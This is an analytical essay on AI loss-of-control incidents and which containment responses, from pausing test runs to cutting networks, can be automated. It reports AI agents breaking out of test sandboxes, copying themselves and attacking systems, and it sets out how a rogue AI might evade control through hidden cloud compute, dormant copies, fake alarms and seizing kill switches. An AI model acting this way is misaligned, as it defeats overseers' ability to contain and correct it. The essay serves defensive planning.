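Many security specialists thought the warning was exaggerated, and Sabin (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify called taking over the entire internet nearly impossible, even for AI agents, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel, another security firm, found the idea far-fetched and said that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how they would come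 about.

Rob T. Lee of SANS raises the objection most relevant to speed. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little to run, but AI agents need a model and computing power. Lee called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If the agents use a commercial model, the provider can watch them and cut them off, and if they use an openly downloadable one, somebody has to pay for the computing.

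John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly told the Associated Press that the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models could copy themselves to other systems (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). But Palisade had already shown smaller models doing this on easy targets. Thickstun also argued that few places in the world could host the models, because they need massive data centres. This argument is stronger, at least for frontier models.

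Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI might escape human control by renting computers from a cloud provider that didn't know what it was hosting, or by running on machines whose owners were paying for it without noticing. This might well work for a while on a small scale, but an internet-wide swarm would need so many GPUs that somebody would probably notice the bill.

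Others objected to Amodei's reading of the July incident. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the incident negligence, and Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) argues that the word "rogue" treats software as a person. These criticisms are a good reason to build better sandboxes, but they matter less for speed, because an agent that breaks into machines to pass a test can spread just as fast as one that seeks power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

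Some specialists thought a smaller version of the warning was realistic. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage and would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to do it. In 2024, one faulty update from a security company accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would still be far more than NotPetya caused, which the White House put at about $10 billion. A takeover of the whole internet by September 2027 seems very unlikely, but an AI-run attack as costly as NotPetya seems quite possible.

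### What would settle the disagreement

Several of these disputes turn on things that researchers can measure:

- If researchers time whole phases again with each new generation of models, they can see which limits hold. In Palisade's chain, each copy took about 54 minutes. If that time levels off near what it takes to move and load the files, thinking speed matters less than its advocates believe. If it keeps falling, perhaps because smaller models become good enough, people will have much less time.
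- Developers can plant misbehaviour in their own systems and count how often monitors catch it. A catch rate that falls as models improve would support Bostrom's fear of a hidden build-up. A steady rate would be reassuring, though only about the kinds of misbehaviour that someone thought to plant.
- METR's judgement tests are worth watching as closely as its time horizons. A model that designs useful evaluations, or can reliably tell good plans from bad ones, is closer to being able to run a long secret campaign.
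- The hardware that a dangerous model needs will show how long Lee's leash is. If a model that runs on one household computer could do what the July agents did, a few hidden copies would be a much greater threat.
- For the physical limits, the thing to measure is how long it takes to get from a digital design to a working product without human hands. As long as that takes months and needs many cooperating people, an AI that can think in seconds still has to wait.

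Amodei's deadline is a weaker test than it looks, because if nothing happens by September 2027, he may have overestimated the agents, or developers may have contained them better after July. A large AI-run botnet would be more informative, especially if it was still running a month after its victims began cleaning their machines.

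## Which responses can be left to machines?

Nobody knows how much time a future rogue AI would leave for a response, but the people who run AI systems have to decide now what their software may do without human approval. They can decide this separately for each response by comparing the harm from waiting for a person with the harm from acting by mistake.

### A rule for acting before people decide

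Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, H the extra harm that a genuine rogue AI would do while people decide, and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting at once is better than waiting when

p × H > (1 − p) × C.

This is a shorter form of the inequality from missile defence, with H combining the size of the loss and the chance that a person would be too late. It means a machine may act as long as there are fewer than H ÷ C false alarms for every genuine one.

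Suppose software can pause a cluster of machines running AI tests. One alarm in ten is genuine, a real incident would do $2 million of extra damage before people reached a decision, and a needless pause wastes $50,000 of computing time. The expected benefit of pausing is 0.1 × $2 million, or $200,000 per alarm, and the expected cost is 0.9 × $50,000, or $45,000. The benefit far exceeds the cost, and would still exceed it if only one alarm in 40 were genuine.

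Suppose the software could cut off a whole country's internet, and that a needless cut would cost $10 billion. If one alarm in ten is genuine, an automatic cut is worthwhile only if the AI would do more than $90 billion of extra harm while people were deciding. If the extra harm would be $1 billion, at least 91% of alarms would have to be genuine, and if it would be $100 million, at least 99%.

H is only the harm caused by the delay. If an AI does $100 billion of damage evenly over 100 days, an hour's delay adds about $42 million, so an hour's meeting is worth holding if it avoids a $10 billion mistake. But if the AI would finish copying out its weights during that hour, H could be close to the whole $100 billion.

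The rule assumes that the automatic response always works, that people who take their time decide correctly, and that nobody causes false alarms on purpose. It also measures everything in dollars, which is awkward when the harm is deaths. The biggest difficulty is estimating p, because there have been so few genuine incidents that any figure is partly a guess. The safest responses to automate are therefore those that pass even if the guess for p is several times too high, as the test-cluster pause does.

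### From pausing a run to using force

The possible responses form a ladder. The times below are rough estimates, and they start when a person or a program decides to act.

| Response | Time to take effect | Can people undo it? | Who can authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a run | Seconds | Yes, from the last saved state | Software, or any on-call engineer |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds to minutes | Yes, by issuing new ones | Software, or the security team |
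| Isolate machines | Seconds with software already installed, hours by hand | Yes, by reconnecting them | Software for a few machines, senior security staff for a whole office |
| Shut down a data centre | Minutes to hours if the owner cooperates, possibly weeks if not | Mostly, though customers lose service in the meantime | The owner's management, or a court |
| Cut regional or national networks | Hours to days | The connection comes back, but some harm from the outage may be permanent | A national government, working with network operators |
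| Use force, for example against a data centre | Hours to weeks | No | The head of government, within the law on armed conflict |

Pausing a run, revoking credentials and isolating a few machines are quick, cheap and easy to undo, so they pass the rule under a wide range of assumptions. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises AI developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and these three fit that description. Other industries automate much more expensive stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that refineries and chemical plants have standard safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous.

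The number of machines affected matters as much as the type of response. Isolating five laptops by mistake annoys five people, but isolating 5,000 could close a hospital. Similarly, a company that shuts down a data centre used only for training loses some of its own work, while shutting down one that serves customers hurts everyone who depends on it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and tells organisations to plan for one. As more organisations come to rely on AI, C will rise for every response that takes a popular model offline.

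### How a pause buys time

With an automatic pause, the machine makes only the urgent decision, whether to stop the activity for now. People then decide whether to allow it again, which usually isn't urgent. While the pause holds, H is close to zero, so there is little reason to let the machine do anything more drastic by itself.

People can use a pause to find out whether a weak alarm is genuine. Suppose a check flags 95% of genuine incidents but also 10% of false alarms. If the alarm has a 10% chance of being genuine, one positive check raises that to 51%, and a second, independent one raises it to 91%. Each check might take an hour, and without a pause the AI would keep working during both.

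A pause works only if it stops everything that matters. If the AI already has a copy running elsewhere, that copy will carry on while people investigate the paused one. The pause should also save the contents of the machine's memory, because otherwise it may destroy evidence that investigators need. If nobody answers the alarm, the activity should stay paused. With a timer that restarts it after an hour, the activity might resume before anyone responds, especially if the alarm goes off at three in the morning.

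### Trading halts

Stock and futures exchanges have used automatic pauses for decades. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Such a fall is dangerous partly because of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each automatic sale can push the price down further and trigger the next one.

By 1:45:28 pm Chicago time, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had dropped by more than 1% in about half a second. When the exchange's software detected that further stop orders would push the price past a set limit, it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still place some kinds of order, but no trades went through. Duffy (2010) told the US Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* that the price stopped falling at that point and rose by almost 4% in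 the three minutes after trading resumed. Some individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling for minutes.

Duffy chaired the company that owns the exchange, so he had an interest in praising its software, and the market might have recovered anyway. But the contrast with the shares that had no pause is reasonably good evidence that the five-second pause helped.

Exchanges also had a market-wide halt in place that day, but it did not trigger because at that time of day it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by just under 10%. US exchanges later added five-minute pauses for individual shares and lowered the threshold for the first market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

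The pandemic set off four of these halts in March 2020, each lasting 15 minutes. One came a second after the market opened. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group consisted of exchanges, a regulator and trading firms, most of which helped to run the system they were reviewing. On three of the four days, the index finished lower than it had been at the halt, so the halts didn't prevent the fall, but they gave people time to decide what to do.

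On those days, the futures exchange had to halt its own contracts by hand. Its staff were already on a conference call waiting for the announcement, but they still took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. A minute is therefore close to the best people can do when they know what is coming and have nothing to decide.

Exchanges have two advantages over anyone trying to contain an AI. They can measure what they care about, the price, every second, while no comparable number shows whether an AI is under control. Traders also aren't trying to defeat a trading pause, although they do go around it. Duffy complained that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares in 2010, orders went to other venues with fewer buyers, which made the fall worse. An AI shut out of one cluster might likewise move to another, so a pause has to cover every place where the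 AI can run.

### A defensive update that crashed eight million computers

The faulty security update that grounded flights in 2024 shows what can happen when a fast automatic defence is widely used. CrowdStrike's software runs on millions of Windows computers and can block attacks on its own. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent out a file of new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* says the rules were meant to catch a newly observed form of malicious activity. An error in the file crashed Windows.

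CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Many couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of installations of the affected type were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

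The company tried changes to the program itself on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the detection rules skipped this process because they were meant to respond to new threats quickly. A bug in the program that checked the rules before release let the faulty file through.

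The outage is evidence of how large C can get when one system controls millions of machines. It doesn't show how often automatic defences misfire, because no alarm, true or false, set it off. False alarms at separate companies happen at different times and usually do limited damage, but a mistake in a shared rule affects everyone at once, including the people who would have helped with the repairs.

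CrowdStrike promised to release such rules in stages. If it had sent the faulty file to 1% of machines and waited an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. Staging slows a defence, and Slammer would have finished spreading within that hour. But an AI that needs about an hour to copy itself would have doubled its numbers only once. Against most of the threats measured so far, there would be time to start a defence on a few machines and extend it after a short check.

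### Accidents and adversaries

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) assigns automatic and human responses according to the cause of the incident. Its framework covers only extreme cases, in which regaining control is very costly or impossible. The loss of control may be accidental, with nothing working against people. For example, many AI systems might react to one another so fast that they use up a country's electricity before anyone can step in. It may also be adversarial, meaning that an AI deliberately resists the people trying to stop it.

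Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These trip automatically and reset quickly, as trading halts do. The problem should end once the systems can no longer affect one another. Against an adversarial AI, people should authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A quick reset would be dangerous because the AI could leave dormant copies behind and start again once the restrictions are lifted.

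Each track has three classes of severity:

| Class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response |
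| 2 | Shutdowns coordinated across many countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of response only when the incident does about as much damage as the response would. The decision rule gives the same result when an alarm is as likely to be true as false. Under the framework, class 2 responses generally should not have automatic breakers, because a false alarm would do so much harm. The exception, with extreme thresholds, is for cases where people can no longer respond at all.

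The distinction between accidents and adversaries makes sense for deciding when to lift a restriction, but is hard to use in the first few minutes. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but didn't know whose they were or what their goal was. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players advising the US president on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents needed to work out who was behind it before they could shape the international response. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell the two causes apart.

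The framework also puts one of the most urgent cases on the slower track. This is the brief period after a capable AI gains its independence but before it sets up backup copies. Because the AI is an adversary, people would have to authorise each step, although this may be the last chance to stop it easily. It seems better to let software take the small class 0 steps whatever the cause, and to use the cause to decide who may reverse them.

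### Slow responses to a global threat

Deciding faster saves little time with the most drastic responses because they take so long to carry out. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world.

One response is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, with gaps between them for the atmosphere to recover. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, so nobody knows how many computers would survive. Other nuclear powers might also think they were under attack and retaliate.

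Another response is to shut down the internet. The US government could try to switch off the 13 root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States. But many other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Even after that, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The government could instead try to stop the largest networks from passing traffic to one another. That would require control of companies in many countries, and monitoring systems might automatically undo the change.

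The last of the three measures is to release specialised AI tools that hunt down the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needs. Vermeer considers these tools more promising but highly speculative, and warns that people might lose control of them too. None of the three looks reliable.

Suppose officials take an hour to decide on a shutdown that needs a day to work. Automating the decision would cut the total from 25 hours to 24. Governments would save much more time by making agreements with network operators and other countries in advance, which Vermeer also recommends. But if software can pause a test run in ten seconds, automating an hour-long decision cuts the total from about an hour to ten seconds.

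US officials currently couldn't cut the power to even one data centre both quickly and legally, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). If the owner refused, the government would probably have to go through the courts. Officials would also need to know which building the AI was in. Cutting the grid connection might not shut the data centre down, because on-site backup power kept data centres running when their grid connection failed in two recent events.

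Lawmakers have concentrated on who gives the order. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require leading US developers to build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Frazier (2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would pull such a switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*). In late November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* discussed three emergency-shutdown proposals from California and Congress, none of which had become law. The UK government has rejected calls for a kill switch, according to Hale (2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

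A switch that waits for a government order won't stop anything within seconds. Requiring developers to build one could still save a lot of time, because they would have to find out in advance where all their models run, which OpenAI apparently didn't know in July.

### Alarms set off on purpose

An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic response can use it as a weapon. If a government's software shuts down the country's internet when an alarm goes off, an attacker can cause a blackout with a convincing fake alarm instead of attacking the network.

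The ratio H ÷ C roughly measures how vulnerable a response is to fake alarms. For the test-cluster pause it is 40, so an attacker would have to fake more than 40 alarms for every genuine one before the pauses did more harm than good. For the internet cut it is 0.1 if waiting does $1 billion of harm, so even one fake alarm for every genuine one would make the automatic cut a very bad policy.

A rogue AI might also set off false alarms until annoyed staff turned the system off, or get the software to isolate the defenders' own machines. Vermeer notes that a built-in kill switch would let people remove a defensive AI after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

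Operators can limit the damage by capping what the software may do on its own, for example to isolating 20 machines an hour. An attacker could then use up that limit with fake alarms and attack the twenty-first machine, much as decoys can empty the magazine of a Phalanx gun. So when the software reaches its limit, it should alert a person rather than simply stop responding.

Requiring two separate signals before a machine responds also makes it harder for an attacker to trigger a false alarm, but it means missing more genuine attacks. If an attacker has a 50% chance of faking each signal, the chance of faking both is 25%. But if each signal detects 90% of genuine attacks, both together detect only 81%. These figures assume that the signals are independent, and an attacker will look for a trick that fools both. If the response is a pause that causes little disruption, the extra missed attacks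 may do more harm than the false alarms. If the response shuts down a whole site, it seems operators should require at least two signals.

A forged message from a manager can trick a person into responding, just as a fake alarm can trigger an automatic response. But a person who receives a strange order to disconnect a city can phone someone to check. The call takes a few minutes, a small delay when the response itself takes hours.

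### When people have time and still choose wrongly

Another reason to automate, besides speed, is that people misjudge alarms even when they have plenty of time, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. The decision rule can include these mistakes in H. If people wrongly dismiss one genuine alarm in five, and each dismissal leads to $10 million of damage, H is $2 million even if they decide instantly. That is the same figure that justified pausing the test cluster.

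Automation still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to write the machine's rules. Hugging Face's alert in July and CrowdStrike's check of its new rules were automated, and both failed. An automatic system repeats its designers' mistake every time the same situation comes up, while two engineers on different shifts might judge it differently.

The risk of misjudgement is a better argument for changing the default, as OpenAI did after July when it made pausing the rule for any alarm that staff can't quickly dismiss. If a test keeps running unless someone stops it, staff who are unsure, tired or eager to finish are more likely to let it continue. To pause a test automatically, a system only has to detect a breach of a limit that people set beforehand, such as traffic leaving a sealed test environment. It doesn't have to determine whether the AI has gone rogue.

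Staff who used to click "ignore" may learn to click "resume" just as quickly, especially if nine in ten pauses are unnecessary. An automatic pause would not have prevented OpenAI's hasty restart in July either. Before a test can restart, a developer could require a written explanation of how the agents got out, approved by someone outside the team that wants the results.
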